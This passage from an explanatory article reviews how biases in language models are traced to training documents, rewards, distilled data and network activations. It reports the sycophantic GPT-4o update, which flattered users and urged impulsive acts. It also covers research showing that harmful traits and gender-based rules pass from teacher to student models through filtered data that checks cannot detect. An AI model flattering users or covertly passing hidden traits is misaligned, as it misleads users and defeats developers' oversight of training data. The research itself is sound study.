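Facts were harder to trace. The researchers tested a second model, trained on Wikipedia, on statements such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland." For each fact, they removed every sentence that mentioned both entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only the rarer one. Accuracy on the 3,221 facts that Wikipedia supported well enough for the test fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Only 261 facts depended on the removed sentences in the way the test required. For those, at most 26% of the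 top ten sentences mentioned both entities, compared with 35% for the model trained on the openly licensed corpus.

Sindlinger and colleagues also tried BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. On "himself" and "herself" it was right every time, compared with 30% for the best influence function. The two sentences in each pair differ only in that word, so a keyword search only has to find other sentences containing it. BM25 matched the best influence function on questions such as "Which girls ran?" and did worse on the other two patterns and on facts. A compute-heavy method for tracing bias should therefore have to beat a search for the obvious words before anyone relies on it.

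The scoring method suits research on bias well. For each score in the table, the researchers subtract an example's influence on the unacceptable sentence from its influence on the acceptable one, which cancels whatever the two sentences have in common. For "himself" and "anymore", influence on the acceptable sentence alone was not enough to find the pattern. Ordinary model outputs don't come with a second sentence for comparison, but bias tests often already consist of pairs, such as two résumés that differ only in the name.

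In other respects, the test was easier than tracing a stereotype. The researchers chose patterns that plausibly depend on particular sentences, and their models were small. They trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of the cases where the full model was right and the filtered one was wrong.

### Relevant text that looks irrelevant

Many of the top-ten sentences that lacked the pattern were still related to it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" links "boy" to a masculine pronoun, though not to "himself". For the Wikipedia facts, K-FAC often returned sentences that mentioned only one of the two entities, and sometimes fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute the fragments to how they rescaled gradients, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

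Whether the other sentences were errors depends on what the model learned from them. Dai and colleagues tested this by retraining. They studied 15 grammatical patterns in models with about 67 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. For each pattern, they ranked the training sentences by influence, excluded those that contained the pattern, and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then trained new models without these sentences, and others without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

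Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for all 15 patterns and in all five models the researchers trained, by a median of about 12 percentage points. The effect was specific to the pattern, since removing the sentences selected for one pattern lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points. For the five patterns common enough to test this way, removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern lowered accuracy less than removing the influential sentences that did not contain it.

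Reading the top of a list is therefore a poor way to judge it. An auditor who looked for sentences containing the pattern would have dismissed most of these lists as noise, even though the sentences on them had a large effect.

### The word-embedding experiments

The clearest success in tracing a social bias to documents came from a much simpler kind of model. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, used a well-known test of whether science words are closer to male words, and arts words to female ones. For each science or arts word, the test computes $g$, its average similarity to words such as "he" minus its average similarity to words such as "she". The bias is

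$$B = \frac{\text{mean } g \text{ of science words} - \text{mean } g \text{ of arts words}}{\text{standard deviation of } g}$$

In embeddings trained on New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007, it came to 1.14, where zero means no difference.

Brunet and colleagues used an influence function to estimate how much removing each article would change the bias. To make the calculation feasible, they treated each word's numbers separately and held the model's other parameters fixed. They could not check the estimates for single articles, because one article's effect was too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between training runs. Instead, they removed sets of 10 to 10,000 articles, retrained with several random seeds, and found that the predictions correlated almost perfectly with the measured changes ($r^2$ of at least 0.985). The predictions were too small when a removal reversed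 the bias, but they still ranked the sets correctly.

Removing 0.07% of the articles reversed the bias. Removing the 10,000 articles that had contributed most, less than 1% of the corpus, also cut the bias of word2vec, a different embedding method, from 1.35 to 0.11. In a corpus of simple Wikipedia articles, removing the ten documents chosen using the influence function reduced the bias by 40%, compared with 4% for the ten chosen by counting which words occur together.

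Most of the top 50 articles made sense. Those that increased the bias included obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of an academy of sciences, nearly all men. An article about unequal pay and recognition for women in astronomy was among those that reduced it. But a large share of the most influential articles concerned astronomy or contained the word "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their groups. A rare word's numbers depend on few documents, so a handful of articles can change them a lot, which also changes the test score.

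This makes the 0.07% less impressive than it sounds. The articles that reversed the score contained much of what the newspaper had printed using a few rare words that happened to be in the test, not most of what it had printed about men, women and science. The word2vec result does not remove this doubt, because the researchers measured it with the same words. A separate measure, which projects words onto a line from male to female, also shifted in the expected direction, but it used the same word lists. A low score after such a removal may therefore hide a bias that remains in the rest of the vocabulary.

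### Unsafe examples and their look-alikes

Treating each word separately does not work for a language model, because the same parameters help to process every word. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on language models of up to 8 billion parameters. One of its tasks is called "toxicity/bias filtering", although the data consist of unsafe chats, not stereotypes. The researchers mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary ones, fine-tuned models on the mixture, and used each method to rank the examples. They then made the task harder by adding safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as refusals to answer a toxic request.

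The table gives average results for Llama 3.2 1B. A method scores close to 1 if it ranks the unsafe examples first. EK-FAC is a refined version of K-FAC, and LESS is another gradient-based method. The two safety classifiers are models trained to recognise unsafe text, and use no information about the model under study.

| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 |
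| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| Similarity of internal activations | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The attribution methods failed to distinguish harmful answers from refusals, because both follow the same kind of request. A similar error would be serious in work on stereotypes. An article that criticises a stereotype shares vocabulary with one that spreads it, so a method that relies on vocabulary might lead a developer to delete both.

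However, the comparison is a little unfair to attribution, because an attribution method should find the text that changed the model, while a classifier finds text that looks unsafe, whether or not the model learned from it. A fairer test is to remove examples and retrain. When Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest, the retrained models were safer.

### Attributing a concept instead of one output

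Attribution methods may follow surface features partly because they start from a particular text. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose violent advice about revenge also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. An ordinary influence function linked the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, which had nothing to do with the violence.

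Kowal and colleagues proposed to replace the query's loss with the strength of a concept inside the network. They first find a direction $v$ in the activations that represents a trait such as malice. If $a(x)$ stands for the activations on a text $x$, the strength of the trait is $f_v(x) = v^{\top} a(x)$. The score of a training example $z$ is then

$$\nabla f_v(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(\theta^*, z)$$

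The method still needs an input text, but the score now depends on how that text activates the trait, not on its exact words. For the advice about revenge, the new scores pointed to training examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. In related work, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces units inside a network to the training examples that shaped them.

To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half were harmful. The harmful halves contained offensive opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or faulty solutions to maths problems. Another language model rated how "evil" the fine-tuned model's answers were from 0 to 100. The researchers then removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and measured the rating again. On all four datasets, the rating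 fell more when they chose the examples with Concept Influence than with ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top-ranked examples raised the rating. For insecure code, it was about 1 with the full set and roughly ten times as high with the selected examples.

The results were much the same for Llama 3.1 8B and for sycophancy. Kowal and colleagues did not test a social bias, and choosing a direction for one would be difficult. A direction for gender responds to all text about gender, fair or unfair, so tracing a preference for male applicants would require a direction for the preference itself.

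Concept Influence is as slow as an ordinary influence function, taking 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, plus the time needed to estimate the curvature. At that rate, 200,000 preference pairs would take nearly three days. The researchers show mathematically that the full score can be roughly approximated by measuring how strongly an example activates the direction, which took only 57 seconds. This quick method even worked best on a real set of human-written conversations. Fine-tuning on all the data raised the "evil" rating from 0.5 to 2.3, while using only the 5% of examples with the safest scores under this method gave a rating of 0.8, and the model followed instructions just as well. But the method sometimes failed completely on the faulty maths solutions, which do not look malicious, and a developer looking for an unexpected source of bias would need it to work in such cases.

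### Different methods, different lists

If several attribution methods measured the same thing, they would give similar lists of documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares twelve methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activations, a separate model's representation of the text, and shared words. The researchers fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets and had every method score 1,000 documents.

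Methods from different families agreed very little, regardless of the model. Methods within a family agreed more, but still only partly. In one test, the researchers used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families. Even this may overstate the agreement, because the test fits a separate prediction rule for each query, and that rule can reverse the order, so two methods with opposite rankings could still score well. Gradient methods with and without a correction for curvature did well on this test, although their full rankings hardly correlated. Kowal and colleagues also found only moderate correlations, of 0.37 to 0.45, between Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions on three of their four datasets.

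Low agreement makes a single method's list weak evidence, but it does not prove that all the methods are wrong, since they may pick up different parts of the truth. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports a convenient claim about which data mattered. A developer in a dispute over a biased hiring model could do this to blame a supplier's dataset or clear its own.

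### Running the question backwards, or tagging the data in advance

Calculating a gradient for every training example takes a lot of compute, and some newer methods avoid it. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) presents a method called DABGO, which works in reverse by testing how training on the model's own output would affect its predictions of the training data. DABGO makes two copies of the model and trains each for ten small steps, one to make the output more likely and the other to make it less likely. It then compares the two copies' losses on each training text and ranks the texts by the size of the difference.

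Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on small models trained on Wikipedia abstracts or on old books. For four passages generated by the model trained on books, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 training texts that DABGO ranked highest and retrained from scratch. The retrained models predicted the passages less well than models retrained without the texts picked out by TrackStar, BM25 or a text-similarity search. Four passages is a small sample, and DABGO's ranking ignores whether a text made the output more or less likely. Someone tracing a bias would need to know this, because deleting a text that had counteracted the bias would make the bias worse.

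A developer can also build a record of sources into a model during training. In *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each training dataset has its own tag. The model is trained on every example twice, once normally and once with a special marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. After training, anyone who puts the marker before a question gets an answer followed by a tag. In tests with five datasets and two 8-billion-parameter models, the tag was right about 96% of the time on new questions.

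That figure measures how well the model recognises datasets more than whether they caused its answers. The new questions came from the same five datasets, so the model only had to learn what each dataset looks like. A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters and no access to the main model's internals did slightly better, at about 98%. Neither result shows that removing the named dataset would change the answer. The tags also identify whole datasets rather than individual documents, and a developer cannot add them to a finished model without training it further. Mo and colleagues defend working at the dataset level by arguing that complex behaviour usually comes from the overall make-up of datasets, and that developers tend to add or remove data in bulk.

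### What a ranked list shows about a diffuse stereotype

A method that ranks training documents by their influence on a bias will put some at the top even if none of them matters much. Suppose that a stereotype adds ten points to a model's bias score and comes from a million sentences that contribute equally. A perfect method could rank any 1,000 of them highest, and all of them would plausibly express the stereotype, but removing them would lower the score by only 0.01 points. Changing only the random seed moved Pythia 410M's CrowS-Pairs score by up to 3.94 points, so nobody could detect such a small change by retraining once. Lowering the score by 3.94 points would require removing 394,000 of the sentences.

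Real stereotypes are probably not spread this evenly, but some evidence suggests that they also draw on many documents. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) reports that networks still learned a concept after examples were removed, and that no small set of examples was critical. Stereotypes in language models also follow how often words occur together across the whole corpus, and a great many documents contribute to that statistic.

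A list of documents suspected of causing a bias is good evidence if removing them and retraining with several seeds changes the bias more than removing the same number of random documents. Dai and colleagues met this standard for grammar, and Brunet and colleagues came close to it for word embeddings. A positive result shows that the documents contributed to the bias in that model and on that measure, and the size of the change shows how much they contributed as a group. A negative result is harder to interpret because the bias may be spread across many documents, the method may have chosen the wrong ones, or the retrained model may have learned the same stereotype from other texts.

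For a diffuse stereotype, it may be more useful to study larger groups of text, such as everything from one website or on one topic. Adding up the influence scores of the documents in a group is a first step that takes relatively little computation, but it can miss their combined effects. Retraining without the whole group, as in the models trained without Reddit, avoids this problem. This is practical with small models because testing ten groups takes ten sets of training runs, rather than the billions needed to test each document separately. Outsiders can do this only when the developer has released the training data.

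## Can a bias arise when nothing in the data looks biased?

Removing documents can reveal where a bias came from only if it came from those documents. A bias can also come from a reward, the score that a model's answers receive during reinforcement learning, or from training text written by another model, with no visible connection to the bias. In 2026 OpenAI traced one odd habit of its models to a reward, and *Nature* published experiments in which a model picked up a preference for owls from lists of numbers.

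### How OpenAI traced the goblins

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors and seemed harmless.

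With GPT-5.4 the increase was larger, and this time it had a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the options, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy conversations produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other response:

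$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

An instruction to be playful might explain this by itself, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the goblins, because they seemed to become more common with each release. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning, matching those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it tended to score the answers that mentioned these creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

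That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instruction, but as training went on, goblins also became more common without the instruction, by nearly the same proportion. Reinforcement learning changes parameters that the model uses in every conversation, so a habit rewarded in one setting can appear in others.

The habit then got into the data. OpenAI uses some of its models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A developer who started from this dataset could have traced the goblins to those examples, and deleting them might well have helped, but the reward had led the models to write them in the first place.

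OpenAI's audit is good evidence because it compared answers to the same task, which rules out the possibility that some tasks call for more goblins. But it does not show whether the reward favoured the creatures themselves or a playful style in which they are common. The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. The direct test would be to train the same model with and without the reward. OpenAI removed the reward from later training, but it also filtered creature words out of the data, and it gives no figures for the effect of either change. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, but that mainly shows that the Nerdy instruction led the model to mention them.

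This bias was unusually easy to trace. A computer can count how often a word appears, but a tendency to underrate certain applicants shows up only when someone compares matched résumés. OpenAI also had records of which personality each user had chosen, what its models had written during training and how each reward had scored that writing. Most of the mentions of goblins came from one small part of the product, which pointed to one reward. If twenty rewards had each slightly favoured goblins, the same audit would have found twenty weak tendencies and no obvious main cause.

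However, GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, OpenAI resorted to telling the model in Codex, twice in the same prompt, never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. This instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the network. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the instruction, for users who wanted the model to talk about goblins again.

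### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

An earlier inquiry by OpenAI was less conclusive. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names a new reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as a likely contributor to the model's sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The same update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

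A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has a weight of 0.9 and user ratings a weight of 0.1, the totals are

$$\text{honest: } 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.76 \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.63$$

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the honest answer gets 0.64 and the flattering one 0.72, so training now favours flattery. Each reward still gives every answer the same score as before. The bias comes from how the two rewards are weighted, so it can't be found in any document or in either reward alone.

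Combinations like this also make it harder to tell how much each source contributed. If the sycophancy required several changes together, undoing any one of them would have removed it, so each change would seem responsible for all of the sycophancy. OpenAI does not report undoing the changes one at a time.

Nobody can trace a bias before noticing it, and OpenAI's tests had missed the model's sycophancy. The update did well on standard evaluations, users in a small trial liked it, and no test before launch specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later said that was the wrong decision.

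### Biases in the reward itself

OpenAI does not explain why the Nerdy reward favoured creatures. Many rewards come from reward models trained on human preferences, and these models have biases of their own. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier research aimed at fixing them. Scores also depended on the order of the answers and on whether an answer resembled a particular language model's style.

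Reward models inherit biases from pretraining, including preferences for certain values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When asked to score every possible one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest, and the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The researchers then trained similar pairs of models themselves. The gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then held steady. With about 100,000 or more preference pairs, the difference between Gemma and Llama mostly disappeared, but reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both.

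A developer who traces a bias to a reward model may not be able to trace it further, because reward models are often built on another company's network, and that company may not have released its pretraining data.

### Learning to love owls from lists of numbers

Training a model on another model's output can pass on a bias and leave even less evidence than a reward does, since a reward at least produces scores that its owner can examine. Developers often use this method, called distillation, to make smaller or cheaper models. A "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher".

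Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, reported that distillation can transmit traits unrelated to the text. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In the main experiment, the researchers instructed a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only replies that matched a strict format of numbers and punctuation. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists and asked it about its favourite animal.

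Fine-tuning on numbers could change a model's favourite animal for reasons unrelated to the teacher, so the researchers trained a control student on numbers from the same model without the owl instruction. Students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) puts the increase for owls at 48 percentage points.

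Computer code and step-by-step solutions to maths problems also transmitted traits. When the researchers made a teacher broadly harmful, students trained on its numbers gave harmful answers, even after numbers with bad associations, such as 666, had been removed.

To check whether the filter had missed something, Cloud and colleagues read many of the examples, asked language models to look for the hidden trait, and gave models the examples as context to see whether they would pick it up. None of these checks reliably detected the trait. In an independent reproduction, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to distinguish the numbers produced by a teacher model that favored pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

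### Why the student has to resemble the teacher

The preference did not pass from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher to a student built on Qwen2.5, but it did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. This suggests that the numbers contain model-specific patterns rather than a signal that any sufficiently capable model could learn.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that supports this explanation. Suppose a teacher and a student start from the same parameters, and the teacher's parameters then change. If the student takes one sufficiently small training step towards imitating the teacher's output, its parameters move closer to the teacher's, whatever the output is about.

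An invented network with two parameters, $p$ and $q$, shows why. Let $p$ be its preference for owls, and let $p + q$ be the number it writes. Both parameters start at 0. The teacher now has $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, so it writes 1. A student that starts at 0 and learns to write 1 raises both parameters equally, because both affect the number equally, and ends up with $p = q = 0.5$. It then has half the teacher's preference for owls, although it trained only on numbers. A student from a different family, whose number is $q + r$, can learn to write 1 without changing $p$.

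The theorem does not prove that language models will acquire a preference for owls. It covers only one small training step, while real fine-tuning takes many, and a student can move closer to its teacher overall without acquiring all of the teacher's traits. The theorem also concerns changes to parameters, and instructing the teacher to love owls does not change its parameters.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, help to fill this last gap. They found that, in two open models, the instruction has much the same effect as adding a single direction to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar direction from the numbers. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. The directions differ between models, which would explain why the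 trait rarely passes from one model family to another.

Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* proposed that particular numbers are tied to particular animals. Telling a model to love the number 087, for instance, made it much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. But Blank and colleagues point to later work in which the preference still passed to student models trained only on other numbers.

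Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the link between numbers and animals has any meaning. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, carried the trait, noise should have weakened the effect. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. This makes a hidden meaning less likely, though it does not prove that accidental connections explain everything.

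### Is it an artefact of cheap fine-tuning?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on how researchers train the student. In LoRA, the cheap fine-tuning method that Itzhak and colleagues also used, the additional parameters form two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, for each of the model's weight matrices $W_0$. The adapted model uses the sum of $W_0$ and their scaled product:

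$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change, and the rank $r$ is the width of the thin matrices. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, LoRA at rank 8 trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

Nief and colleagues varied both the rank and the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes each conversation. The table shows how often the student, Qwen2.5-7B, named the wolf after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. Before training, the student named the wolf 8.9% of the time. During training, it had Qwen's default system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen.

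| System prompt during the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Empty | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |

With the matching prompt, the effect was strong only at intermediate ranks. Without that prompt, the strong preference disappeared and rank made little difference. The effect also disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters. Blank and colleagues, who treat subliminal learning as a real phenomenon with a clear mechanism, also found it only under low-rank training.

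A possible reason is that a student with many free parameters can simply learn which numbers the teacher tends to write, while a more constrained student may have to adopt something like the teacher's preference to reproduce them. Nief and colleagues suggest this but have not established it.

The result matters because large developers can afford to train all of a model's parameters. If subliminal learning requires LoRA, it is an unlikely source of bias in models they train in full. It could still affect the models that many customers adapt with LoRA. The objection may not apply to the original experiments, most of which used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service works, so Nief and colleagues could not test it. Van der Weijden and colleagues report that fine-tuning for those models is no longer available, so this part of the dispute may never be settled.

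Their own reproduction used LoRA at rank 8 and found large differences between models. Qwen2.5 showed a strong effect, Gemma 3 a weaker one and Ministral almost none. Qwen even named dogs, elephants and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that preferred them. Political preferences transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. Qwen named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers after training on ordinary numbers and about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him.

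In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), a group that includes some of the original researchers, report the experiment closest to a social bias. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. Its students trained only on numbers, yet they answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of those with male names. For female names that the teacher had not seen in training, they answered in French on 20.2% of prompts. Training data that contains no names can therefore transmit a rule that treats people differently by the gender of their name.

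However, Dubiński and colleagues had to strengthen the effect by training the students on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which carry more information than the numbers it wrote, and by keeping only the half of the replies most characteristic of the teacher. A student trained on the written numbers alone needed 50 times as many examples and finished at 8.5%. All of these students used LoRA, so the experiment does not resolve the objection about full fine-tuning. The researchers present it as proof that such transfer is possible and do not claim that it happens in commercial models.

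### When ordinary prose carries the preference

Few developers train chatbots on lists of random numbers, so Gisler and colleagues tried ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. Another model scored each paraphrase for accuracy, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and contained no words associated with the animal. Models trained on paraphrases from a model told to love dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than models trained on paraphrases from a neutral one. For eagles, the difference was 11.1 points. The effects for elephants and wolves were small, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

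The researchers then gave the teachers sentences to paraphrase that disparaged their favourite animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The students still came to prefer dolphins, by 18.1 points. Anyone reading this training data would have expected any bias to be against dolphins. The hostile content seems to have had little influence, since a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same sentences did not make students like dolphins less. More strongly negative text might have counteracted the hidden preference.

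The students and teachers in these experiments were copies of the same model, but in *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) reported transfer between model families. They asked a Gemma model to answer everyday questions briefly while expressing a fondness for something such as Catholicism, New York City or Stalin, then removed every answer in which keyword rules or another language model found a trace of that fondness. Qwen and OLMo models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference or a similar one, such as a fondness for Lenin instead of Stalin in some models.

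Draganov and colleagues concede that this isn't strictly subliminal. Public transport came up often in the New York answers, as did the phrase "forging ahead" in the Stalin answers. Some researchers who commented on the work wanted to call it "subtle generalization" and reserve "subliminal" for signals that only the same model can pick up. The distinction is useful for tracing a bias. A good enough reader, perhaps with help from a different model, could in principle find associations that exist in ordinary language, but reading the text more carefully will not reveal those that exist only inside the teacher and its copies.

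### Finding a source that cannot be read

Faint associations may be easier to find in a whole dataset than in any one example. Suppose each answer leans towards New York by 0.02 units, while ordinary variation between answers has a standard deviation of 1. The lean is too small to detect in a single answer. But the average of 10,000 answers has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, which is half the size of the lean.

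Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, applied this idea to data like that of Draganov and colleagues. They represented each answer as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, subtracted the representation of an unbiased model's answer to the same question, and averaged the differences. Then they looked up the 20 terms in a large vocabulary that were closest to that average. For the Catholic dataset, these included "spirituality" and "religion". On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method's accuracy was 0.83 when the researchers could use an unbiased version of the teacher for comparison and 0.46 when they had to use other models.

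This could show an auditor that a dataset relates to religion, but not whether it favours or opposes religion. The test was also fairly easy, because each dataset had only one bias and every answer in it came from a biased teacher. The method relies on the meaning of words, so it has little to analyse in a list of numbers.

Influence functions might do better, since there is some evidence that gradients can detect the hidden signal. Hadley and Gultepe created some of their teacher models by adding a direction to the activations instead of giving an instruction, and the average gradient on the numbers those teachers generated correlated with the added direction. But they warn that even a correct trace would leave unclear how the data relate to the behaviour. A developer might learn that certain lists of numbers caused a preference without knowing why. That would be enough to remove the preference,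 but not to recognise another dataset that would cause one.

The trait a developer finds in the student may also differ from the one in the teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's trait can strengthen a related trait in the student, sometimes more than it strengthens the same trait. A developer who tests the teacher only for the student's bias could therefore wrongly rule out the teacher as the source.

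For most social biases, visible patterns of words in the training data are a better first place to look than subliminal learning. Stereotypes form early in pretraining and follow those patterns, and nobody has yet traced a social bias in a commercial model to subliminal learning. Searching the data is still worthwhile, but if a model wrote the dataset, especially a model related to the student, finding nothing does not rule the dataset out as a source of bias. Filtering has the same limit. OpenAI removed examples with creature words from its fine-tuning data, but if the remaining examples came from the same models that tended to mention goblins, they might still have passed on some of the habit.

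A better test uses the same kind of control as the owl experiment. The developer has an unbiased model answer the same prompts, trains a second student on those answers, and compares the two students. If the second student doesn't have the bias, the first teacher's answers caused it, even if nobody can point to the sentences responsible. To run this test, the developer has to know which model wrote which part of the data, and text collected from the web rarely includes that information.

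## Can a bias be located inside the network?

Few outsiders have the records needed to trace a bias to a reward or a dataset, but searching the finished network requires only its parameters, which anyone can download for an open-weight model. Researchers can change the network's activations while it runs and check whether the bias changes too, and in many experiments it shrinks. They have found it harder to identify a part of the network that produces the bias and does nothing else, and none of these experiments shows how the network learned the bias.

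### Activation patching, step by step

Suppose a language model tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she" rather than "he". The probability of "she" minus the probability of "he" measures this preference. Activation patching uses three runs of the model to find which activations contribute to the preference.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the original sentence, and the researcher saves its activations. The preference is 0.40.
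2. In the corrupted run, the model reads a version without the crucial information. The researcher might replace "nurse" with a meaningless word, or add random noise to the numbers that represent it. The preference falls to 0.10.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted sentence again, but at one place in the network the researcher overwrites the activations with those from the clean run. The model computes everything after that place as usual. The preference is now 0.34.

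The normalized indirect effect is the share of the lost preference that comes back:

$$\frac{\text{restored} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{0.34 - 0.10}{0.40 - 0.10} = 0.8$$

A score of 1 means the patched model behaves as it did in the clean run, and 0 means the patch made no difference. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which uses a similar score, notes that results can also fall outside this range. This can happen if the restored part makes "she" more likely and other parts of the clean run had been making it less likely. The researcher repeats the third step for other layers and other words, and averages the scores over many sentences.

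Patching also works in the opposite direction, by copying corrupted activations into a clean run. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), restoring clean activations shows whether they are sufficient for the behaviour, while corrupting them shows whether they are necessary. If two parts of a network both carry the information that nurses are usually women, restoring either one may bring the preference back, but corrupting only one may change nothing because the other still carries the information.

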